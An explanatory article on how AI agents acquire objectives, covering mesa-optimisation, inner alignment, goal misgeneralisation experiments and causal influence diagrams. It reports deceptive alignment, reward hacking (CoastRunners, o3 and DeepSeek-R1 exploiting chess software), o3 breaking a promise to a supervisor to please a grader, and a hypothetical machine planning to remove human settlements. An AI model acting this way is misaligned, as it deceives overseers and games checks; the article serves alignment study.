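# How an AI agent comes to pursue an objective: intended, incidental and self-modifying optimisation

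## What does it mean for an agent to optimise an objective?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, one after another. A chess program is an agent, and so is the software that steers a self-driving car. The chess programmer supplies the goal of checkmate, and the program finds moves by comparing how well different strategies achieve it. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) points out that nobody writes down the program's moves in advance.

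An objective is the function a system maximises or minimises, which gives each outcome a score. Designers may build an objective into an agent, or training may produce one that nobody intended. The agent may work out each action from the objective, or follow habits that usually serve it. It may have the objective from the start, or acquire it later by altering itself. These differences matter for safety because they affect where a designer should look for problems. Describing them requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards.

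### Policies and utility functions

The standard model splits the world into agent and environment. At each step the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation, often with a reward, which Everitt and Hutter take to be a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of these actions, observations and rewards. A policy maps the history so far to the next action (strictly, to a probability for each possible action). It specifies what the agent would do in any circumstances, but not why.

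A utility function is an objective that the agent holds. It gives each possible history a number, and so it scores whole courses of events, not single moves. Reinforcement learners usually have a discounted sum of rewards as their utility function:

U = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and sets how much distant rewards count. Suppose policy A receives a single reward of 0.5 at step 1, and policy B a single reward of 1 at step 10. With γ = 0.9, A scores 0.45 and B about 0.35. With γ = 0.99, A scores about 0.50 and B about 0.90, so B becomes the better policy.

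An agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to. Everitt and Hutter therefore give it a belief, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the environment, and define the value of a policy π as its expected utility under that belief:

V(π) = E[U | the agent follows π]

An optimal policy is one with the highest value. If the agent with γ = 0.99 believes policy B has only an even chance of yielding its reward, B's value drops to about 0.45 and A is again the better choice. Everitt and Hutter admit that real agents rarely reason this cleanly, but they study the ideal case because it has a consistent theory and because they expect more intelligent agents to come closer to it.

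The model has one assumption that matters a good deal for agents that change themselves: the agent stands outside its environment and touches it only through actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that does reasonably well, under some assumptions, in every environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. A real agent runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, so its actions can reach its own workings. Everitt and Hutter add this to the model with one more equation, in which the policy at the next step depends on the current policy, the state of the world and the action just taken:

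πₜ₊₁ = f(πₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

### Optimised for, and optimising for

A policy can score well on an objective even though the agent makes no use of that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do, its purpose, from what the system itself optimises for, its goal, if it has one. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle well but runs no algorithm. The optimiser is the person who designed the cap, by searching through possible tools for one that would hold the water in.

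In machine learning, a learning algorithm takes that person's place. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose an objective that scores the network's performance, and the learning algorithm searches for parameters that score well. It usually does this by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates what small change to each parameter would improve the score and then makes those changes. An agent's parameters determine its policy, so training amounts to a search through policies.

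The learning algorithm is therefore an optimiser, but the network it produces may not be. Training shapes an image classifier for low error, yet the finished classifier does not, in general, search for anything. Another network could learn to run a planning algorithm that predicts the results of several plans and picks the plan with the best predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model of this sort a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on, because the training objective is used only during training. After that, the network's outputs depend only on what it computes.

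In his work on agency and machine learning, Butlin takes up an account of purpose from philosophy of mind, in which a history of learning or selection can set the standards by which an entity's activities succeed or fail. By those standards, a classifier that mislabels a photograph has failed, even though it had no goal.

### Two ways to recognise an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Because this definition depends on how the system works internally, behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system is an optimiser.

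The main alternative defines an agent as a system whose behaviour an observer can usefully understand as an attempt to optimise an objective. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) lists it among the current definitions of an agent. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophical article on machine agency, adopts the same stance. On this view, it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so yields successful predictions, even if the thing has no consciousness or brain. The two definitions classify familiar cases differently.

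| System | Internal definition | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Not an optimiser; it runs no search | Not an agent in any useful sense; talk of goals adds no predictive power |
| Thermostat | Not an optimiser; it applies one fixed rule | An agent, though a very specialised one |
| Plant | Not an optimiser; it follows heuristics that evolution selected | An agent, so far as "it is seeking light" predicts its growth |
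| Chess program that searches through moves | An optimiser | An agent |

The thermostat also shows that predictions depend on which objective an observer attributes to a system. If its thermometer is in direct sunlight, the thermostat will switch on the air conditioning even in a cool room. The aim of keeping the room comfortable does not predict this. According to *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, the objective that does is the much narrower one of activating the air conditioning when the thermometer registers a certain value. The stance works well for artefacts and animals because people already know roughly what such things are for, but they have no such background knowledge about a large neural network.

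A looser behavioural test may count everything as optimising an objective. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's "behavioural objective" as the one that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. They note that even a brick arguably has one, which assigns 1 to doing what the brick does and 0 to anything else. That objective fits the brick perfectly but is useless. One fix is to require that the objective give a shorter description of the behaviour. *Discovering Agents* objects that this may still include a rock that happens to block a flow of water, since the rock's behaviour is optimal by accident. It instead proposes testing whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different consequences, which the rock would not.

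The internal definition also has problems. It is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents "explicitly". The definition also puts gradient descent, which takes small steps without looking ahead, in the same class as a person planning a career. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently. A reply in an undated forum thread, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, suggests treating optimisation as a matter of degree, so that a system is more of an optimiser the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting points and despite obstacles. The reply also calls the exact boundary an open research question, which seems right.

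The internal definition is still more useful for explaining how an agent comes by its objective. Two agents may behave alike in every test so far, one by searching and one by habit, and then behave differently in a situation that neither has met. The word "optimiser" on its own is best kept for the agent that searches.

### Three questions about an agent's objective

Optimisation is intended when an agent optimises an objective that its designers meant it to pursue. It is incidental when nobody designed it in and it arose as a by-product of training or of pursuing something else. A car's satnav minimises travel time because its makers wrote a route search for that purpose, so its optimisation is intended. Incidental optimisation can arise in a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close. The managers wanted callers' problems solved, but the staff work out which callers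 to pass to a colleague and which to cut off. Nobody at the company planned for them to seek out short calls.

"Meant" here refers to what designers had in mind, which is not always what they wrote down. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about future AI systems, therefore lists written goal specifications and developer-intended goals as separate hypotheses about the goals an AI might end up with. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the match between the designers' intention and the training objective, and "inner alignment" for the match between the training objective and the trained optimiser's objective.

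Optimisation can be direct or heuristic, depending on how the agent computes its action. In direct optimisation, the agent compares options against the objective when it makes a decision. In heuristic optimisation, it does well on the objective by following rules or habits, without making that comparison. A shopper who reads the unit price on every jar of coffee is optimising directly, while one who always buys the shop's own brand because it is usually the cheapest is using a heuristic. When an agent has learned its rules from cases that someone or something has already solved, this is called amortised optimisation, because the system does the search once, in training, and reuses the result.

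Reinforcement learning has a related distinction between model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent plans using an explicit model of its environment. A model-free agent learns to estimate how much reward each available action will bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Practitioners often prefer model-free agents because they avoid the computation needed to simulate what would happen. Everitt and Hutter warn that the distinction isn't always clear, since a model-free agent may build an implicit model in order to learn its estimates. Even *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, which argues that sufficiently strong agents would explicitly pursue a single objective, grants that explicit optimisation is slow and that shallow heuristics often perform just as well.

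Initial optimisation is what the agent carries out as first built or trained, such as a satnav's search for routes. In self-modifying optimisation, the objective or the method results from changes the agent has made to itself. For example, a woman might join a running club to make herself exercise and, a year later, plan her weeks around race times. Her new objective came from a change she made to herself.

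Not every change to an agent is self-modification. Training is not, since an outside process alters the parameters. A comment on the forum post *Two senses of “optimizer”* attributes some of the confusion in older debates to this point, because a system left to itself will not generally turn itself into another kind of optimiser, but a training procedure may make the change possible. In Everitt and Hutter's model, ordinary learning from experience is not self-modification either, because a policy already specifies how the agent will respond to whatever it observes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also excludes "wireheading", in which an agent subverts the evidence or reward coming from the environment.

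In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers self-modifying agents that make suboptimal decisions or have inaccurate knowledge. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* distinguishes an agent's own incentive to reform its inconsistent preferences, which is self-modification, from the incentive for whatever produces the agent, such as a designer or a selection procedure, to make it more consistent from the outside.

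No standard text appears to set out all three distinctions under these names, which bring together lines of work that developed largely separately. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, comes close with a list of reasons to expect goal-directed AI: such systems are likely to be valuable, training may produce them without anyone intending it, and systems that are somewhat goal-directed may become more so over time. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* has a similar list for general agents, meaning agents able to act in many different situations. People might create them on purpose or create them by accident while believing they had built something narrower, or they might emerge spontaneously as a machine improves itself (a possibility that the article rejects). Neither list covers whether the agent searches or follows rules.

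Any combination of these answers is possible. A satnav's optimisation is intended, direct and initial. A network that learned in training to plan towards an objective nobody chose would differ from the satnav only in that its designers did not intend the optimisation. An agent might also begin with useful habits and later write itself a search procedure, with or without its designers' approval.

### Three readings of "incidental"

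Writers on AI use "incidental", "accidental" and "unintended" for three different situations, and the differences have practical consequences.

Designers can end up with an optimiser they did not intend to build. Suppose developers want a predictor, and train a network to predict the next move in recorded chess games. If the network comes to search through moves because searching helps it predict strong players, it has become an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call this "unintended optimization", and worry that such a system might take extreme actions, far outside its intended behaviour, to maximise its objective.

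In another case, designers wanted an optimiser for objective A and got an optimiser for objective B. Everitt and Hutter describe a real example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The developers wanted the agent to win the race, but it found that it could collect more reward by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats as it went. The fault lay in the reward the developers had written. B can also be an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues because it helps with A. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes a hypothetical machine with the task of making pig iron from iron ore. As the machine grows more intelligent, it learns that there is ore beneath human settlements and starts to plan their removal. Its makers intended it to make pig iron, but the goal of removing the settlements is incidental.

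The remaining use of the word involves no optimisation of the effect in question. A satnav that sends thousands of drivers through a village makes the village noisy, but no part of the satnav searches for ways to increase noise. *Discovering Agents* draws this distinction between the incidental influence that a decision may have on a variable and more directed influence. Effects like the noise are side effects, and the term "incidental optimisation" should not cover them, however much harm they do.

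The difference often shows when circumstances change. If the village closes its main road to through traffic, the satnav picks another route and the noise stops, because the software does not look for other ways to make noise. But if the call centre's managers forbid staff to cut callers off, some will find another way to keep their calls short.

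## How can training produce an optimiser that nobody intended?

The call-centre staff could plan before anyone offered them a bonus, but a neural network starts as random numbers. If it ends up planning towards a goal, training produced both the goal and the ability to plan.

Hubinger and colleagues describe how this could happen. Gradient descent (their "base optimiser") adjusts a network only according to how its outputs score on the training objective (their "base objective"). Some parameter settings make the network follow a collection of habits, and others make it search through possible plans. If searching produces better outputs, gradient descent may move the parameters towards a search, although no programmer asked for one. The network is then a mesa-optimiser, and the objective that guides its search is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" comes from Greek and serves as the opposite of "meta".)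 "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

In symbols:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters and π_θ is its policy with those parameters. The network selects the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa, while training selects the parameters whose policy does best on the training objective, O_base. (The formula assumes that the network always finds the best policy for its objective, which a real network would not.) O_mesa affects the training score only through the policy it leads to, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training data get the same score.

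Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes in which every exit door happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Evolution is a rough precedent. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and it produced people who plan for other goals and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, but it shows that selecting for one objective can produce an optimiser that pursues another.

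### When search pays

Search is only useful for some tasks. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following a few simple rules, so there is no reason for training to produce a search for that game. Chess has far too many positions to cover with rules worked out in advance, and when Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the best chess programs used search that their programmers had built in.

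They turn this contrast into a small model. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning habits, in which case it must divide them among N kinds of situation, or on building a search procedure, which the network can apply in full to whatever situation it meets. If a procedure that contributes x bits costs f(x) bits to build, the best amount of search is

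x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

Suppose that P is 100 bits and that each bit of search takes ten bits to build. With 5 kinds of situation, putting all of P into habits provides 20 bits in each, while putting it all into search provides only 10. With 50 kinds of situation, habits provide 2 bits in each and search still provides 10. Search therefore becomes more useful relative to habits as the environment becomes more varied.

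Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every kind of situation needs a completely different policy. In most real tasks, a habit that helps in one situation also helps in others, so the effective N is smaller than it looks, and search becomes worthwhile only at a larger N than the model predicts.

Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general method for solving mazes takes up less space than a list of the turns through one long maze, so a learning algorithm that favours simple solutions might produce a general maze-solver even if it trained on only one maze. Tasks that involve people may also favour search, because people plan, and a network that can predict planning has much of what it needs to plan.

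Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Large networks and networks with memory have more capacity for search. A penalty on running time favours learned heuristics over search, because heuristics run faster.

Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments to test these hypotheses about when to expect search. In 2019 they thought that inducing mesa-optimisation would require an artificial set-up, and that the result would be difficult to confirm because networks were so hard to interpret. Researchers have since begun to study the internals of networks that appear to plan.

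### Getting a search, and getting the wrong objective

Unintended optimisation is a problem whatever objective the resulting search has, while inner alignment is about whether that objective is the right one. Developers can try to avoid unintended search by keeping training tasks narrow, penalising running time, or writing the search procedure by hand so that a learned one would improve performance less. Getting the right objective into a search requires training situations in which the right and wrong objectives lead to different behaviour, or some way to select networks by their internal workings.

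Training can produce a network that searches, and that search can pursue the wrong objective. Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. A penalty on running time discourages search, but if search develops anyway, the penalty favours a substitute for the training objective that is faster to compute. Larger networks can represent an objective more accurately, but they are also more likely to contain a search.

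Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not in every situation it may meet. They illustrate this with cleaning robots that all clean well in training.

| Type | The robot's objective | Why it cleans in training | What it does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect alignment | Sweep dusty floors as many times as possible | Sweeping removes dust | Scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
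| Instrumental alignment | Get as much dust as possible into the vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | Vacuums the soil out of a potted plant |
| Suboptimality alignment | Minimise the amount of stuff in existence | It wrongly treats dirt it has cleaned up as destroyed | Stops cleaning once it has a better model of the world |

Side-effect and instrumental alignment are forms of proxy alignment, in which the agent pursues something correlated with the training objective. In approximate alignment, the agent has nearly the right objective but cannot represent it exactly. Suboptimality alignment is particularly awkward because the agent behaves well only as long as it makes a certain mistake, and making it more capable may remove the mistake. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an agent works out what the training objective is and pursues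 it only as a means to some other goal.

There are several reasons to expect a trained optimiser to pursue a proxy instead of the true objective. Proxies save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who avoids pain needs no such calculation. Many proxies are also simpler to represent than the true objective. And the two often fit the training data equally well. If a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will behave identically.

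Hubinger and colleagues infer from this last point that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, because many more wrong objectives than right ones fit the data. But training does not draw objectives at random, so these numbers alone do not determine how likely each kind is. If the intended objective is easy to learn, training may produce it far more often than its share of the possibilities would suggest.

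### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments have shown that proxies occur. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which a model kept its abilities in a new situation but used them for the wrong goal, even though its feedback in training had been correct. The paper defines goals by behaviour, so a model has a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. Goal misgeneralisation therefore covers agents that act from habit as well as mesa-optimisers.

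DeepMind trained an agent in a simulated 3D world, where it earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalties for visiting them in the wrong order. The world also contained a bot that knew the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed the new bot too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its penalties mounting. Nobody had designed the experiment to produce this failure. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward.

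Researchers designed other cases deliberately. In a small grid world, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

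An agent can also bring about the new situation itself. In another grid world, trees grew back faster the more of them were left standing, and the agent earned reward by chopping them down. Early on, it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it usually chopped down every tree, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct.

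The language model Gopher did something similar without any reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of asking for the values of two unknowns and then evaluating an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. InstructGPT is a less certain case. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave advice on shoplifting. However, OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault.

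More varied training data often helps prevent unintended goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin, but learned to go to the end of the level instead because the two went together in training. Shah and colleagues found that greater variety in training prevented this failure, but it is hard to know in advance which features to vary. Better planning may not help at all. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a biased idea of what is rewarding will pursue the wrong goal more competently if it gets better at predicting the results of its actions.

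These experiments show that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens, because many of the examples were built to demonstrate it.

### Is reward itself the goal?

The agent kept following the misleading bot even though it could see that it was being penalised, so reward was not guiding its choices. This is unsurprising because, in the standard arrangement, the learning algorithm uses reward only to adjust the agent's parameters.

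In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) does not expect training to produce "reward optimisers" by default. He uses the term only for agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later comes to understand what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself. It has never received reinforcement for thoughts about the button, and pressing it would turn the robot into something that presses buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

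Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by pointing out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, including doing the task. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores very thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. He therefore advises developers to think about which computations each reward will reinforce, rather than look for a training objective that would be safe to maximise. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), he later argued that it is needlessly difficult to first capture "what we want" in an objective and then make an AI care about that objective alone.

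Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that if an agent understands the world well, choosing actions that it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to do the task, and gradient descent will favour it over time. Steve Byrnes answered that the agent may come to care about the task early on, while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible when small gaps between reward and task are everywhere. For example, an agent that learns from human ratings can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out what the rater will like.

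The dispute therefore depends on how often reward differs from the intended task during training, and on how settled the agent's goals are by then. The kind of training also matters. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. He had already said that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models. He also acknowledged that training on many different tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, since these are useful in all of them.

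Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that an agent pursuing it doesn't have to work out why doing well in training would serve some other end. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the fact that an agent that seeks reward and an agent that cares about the task can both score highly in training. High scores therefore don't show which of the two training has produced.

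In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and Nitishinskaya (2026) tested whether models would side with the grader over users or developers. They trained the models on invented documents so that what the models believed the grader rewarded conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In one test, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in a training run focused on capabilities had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The tendency to side with the grader generally increased over the training run.

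This supports Christiano's prediction, at least for language models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. It does not show that o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the model was choosing between ways of acting within a task and had no opportunity to take the reward and abandon the task. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* similarly distinguishes an agent that tries to get reinforced from one that does whatever training would have reinforced. We also cannot tell from this kind of behaviour whether the network was running a search.

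The text a model has read also seems to affect whether it pursues reward. The same forecast discusses an Anthropic experiment in which models became more likely to exploit their rewards after training on documents claiming that AI systems do this. The documents in the o3 test may have had a similar effect, but that alone would not explain why the tendency grew during reinforcement learning.

Models also find exploits outside training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a test in which researchers told the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess program. Once the models had inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. They had been told to win, so the test does not show that they were seeking reward, but they did satisfy the letter of an objective in a way that nobody intended.

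### Does training always miss its objective?

Maier and colleagues argue that some mismatch is guaranteed, however well the developers choose their objective. They give the name "objective satisfaction assumption" to the belief that a trained model actually achieves the best possible score on its objective across all the situations it will meet in use. To show that the belief is false, they split the model's shortfall into three parts:

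shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive. Optimisation error arises because training stops before reaching the best fit to those data.

If the lowest error rate anyone could achieve in classifying photographs of insects is 2%, and the best network of the chosen size would reach 3%, the approximation error is 1 percentage point. If the network that best fits the training photographs gets 6% of all photographs wrong, perhaps because it has learned to associate insects with leaves, the estimation error is 3 points. If the developers stop training early and end up with a network that gets 5% wrong, the optimisation error is −1 point and the total shortfall is 3 points.

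That negative number shows a slip in the argument. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, and that any one of them is enough to falsify the assumption. But stopping training early can produce a network that does better on new cases than the one that best fits the training data, and people often stop early for this reason. In principle, this gain could cancel the estimation error entirely. Their conclusion still holds, because no network can beat the best network of its size. The total shortfall is therefore at least as large as the approximation error, which will hardly ever be zero for a finite network on a realistic task.

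The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a model that makes one mistake in a million cases violates the assumption. Maier and colleagues note that others have called the whole shortfall "inner misalignment", but a chess program that plays endgames badly falls short of its objective and still aims at checkmate. Estimation error bears most directly on goals, because it arises where the training data leave open which goal the agent should learn. Even there, the argument shows only that the model will fall short, not that it will pursue something else.

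Maier and colleagues use Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, to argue that a shortfall can become a danger. They consider the gap between the measure that training optimises and what the developers want. If very large gaps are more common than very large successes, selecting hard for a high score will mostly pick out models with large gaps, and further optimisation can do harm. If very large successes are more common, optimisation remains useful. The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions, and nobody knows which case applies to a real AI system. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation. Ignorance about the gap may justify caution, but it does not show that the harmful case is the usual one.

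### Which goals might result?

In AI 2027's forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo (April 2025) considers which goals a highly capable future agent might end up with. He and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated the probability that each kind of goal would feature prominently in the agent's behaviour. The probabilities add up to more than 100% because several kinds of goal can feature prominently at once.

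| Goal | Main argument for it | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written specification | It may play a large part in training | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | AI systems already understand human intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Some parts are easier to train or check than others | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | Trying to get reinforced may be what training reinforces most | 50% | 5% | 20% |
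| Proxies, including generally useful goals such as acquiring resources | Many proxies go along with reward in training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | The agent may absorb roles from its reading or reason its way to new values | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each idea also faces objections. Graders may reward an agent for seeming honest, which works against a specification that tells it to be honest. Most people do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuitry, so perhaps AI systems will not pursue reinforcement either. An agent might learn a proxy because it earns high reward in training, but the intended goal would earn high reward too, so the agent might learn that instead.

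The forecasters differ most over reinforcement, where Kokotajlo's estimate is ten times Larsen's. The o3 experiment, which came more than a year after these estimates, counts in favour of the higher figures, although its model was much less capable than the agent the forecasters had in mind.

All three think a mixture is likely. An agent might weigh several goals against one another, or it might have an "if-else" compromise, in which it pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. They put the chance of an if-else compromise at 80% or more. Kokotajlo gives a very simple example. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it on its way to the corner. It had learned to head for the top right first, and to look for cheese only once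 it was there.

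## When does an agent aim at an effect, and when is the effect a by-product?

Knowing an agent's objective does not settle which effects the agent is trying to bring about. Suppose a social media company trains a recommender, a program that chooses which posts each user sees, to get as many clicks as possible. A year later, its users hold more extreme opinions. The recommender may have pushed them that way because people with extreme opinions click more predictably, in which case changing their opinions was an instrumental goal. Or the change may be a side effect of showing people what they like, which would look the same to the company.

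One way to tell these cases apart is to trace how the recommender's choices could affect its clicks. Another is to ask whether it would choose differently if posts had a different effect on people.

### Tracing paths through a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes connected by arrows. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for what it maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node at the arrow's start can affect it. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it chooses. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent has a reason to influence.

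The recommender is one of their examples. Its decision is which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. Before choosing, it consults a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others, but they also affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect what she clicks on. Two routes therefore lead from the decision to the utility:

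posts → clicks

posts → later opinions → clicks

Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) from a decision node to a utility node. The user's later opinions lie on such a path. The recommender might get more clicks if it could change her original opinions, but changing them can't be an instrumental goal because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

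If no path leads from the posts to a person's opinions, no choice of posts can change those opinions. If no path leads from her opinions to clicks, changing them cannot change the number of clicks. In either case, the recommender cannot gain clicks by changing her opinions.

The formal definition makes "by way of" precise. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

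E[U, with X as decision d would make it] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the agent's utility and d is a decision it could have made. Only X and whatever X affects can differ from what they are under the optimal policy. Suppose a recommender's best policy is to show a user angry political posts, which harden her opinions, and she clicks on 50% of them. Now imagine showing her the same posts but giving her the opinions she would have had after a month of cookery posts. If she would click on only 35%, the hardening of her opinions contributes to the clicks, and the recommender has an incentive to cause it. If she would still click on 50%, whichever other posts had shaped her opinions, it has no such incentive.

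The arrows are the same in both cases, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but never confirm one. An arrow from opinions to clicks means that opinions may affect clicks. It doesn't show whether they do, how large the effect is, or whether the agent is capable enough to exploit it. The test also depends on the diagram having the right arrows.

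Since the test is good at ruling goals out, designers can use it to look for a path to remove. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions coming from a separate model of the user's original preferences. The arrow from her later opinions to the utility disappears, and only one route remains:

posts → predicted clicks

The recommender still has an incentive to find posts that the user would like, but no longer has an incentive to change her mind. The posts may still shift her opinions, but only as a by-product. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from creating an incentive to preserve them. They think removing the incentive is often better, because good arguments and evidence also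 change people's preferences, and a recommender should not try to prevent that.

### Would the agent adapt?

Drawing a causal influence diagram requires deciding which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. *Discovering Agents* proposes identifying them by experiment. A system aims at a variable if it would change its policy when its actions affected that variable differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The water-blocking rock fails this test, so good results alone do not show that a system was aiming at them.

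The paper's main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the wrong way. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3, so it goes right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. The mouse will also change direction if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

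The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, so the experimenter needs another step to find out which outcome the mouse wants for its own sake. She can make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese.

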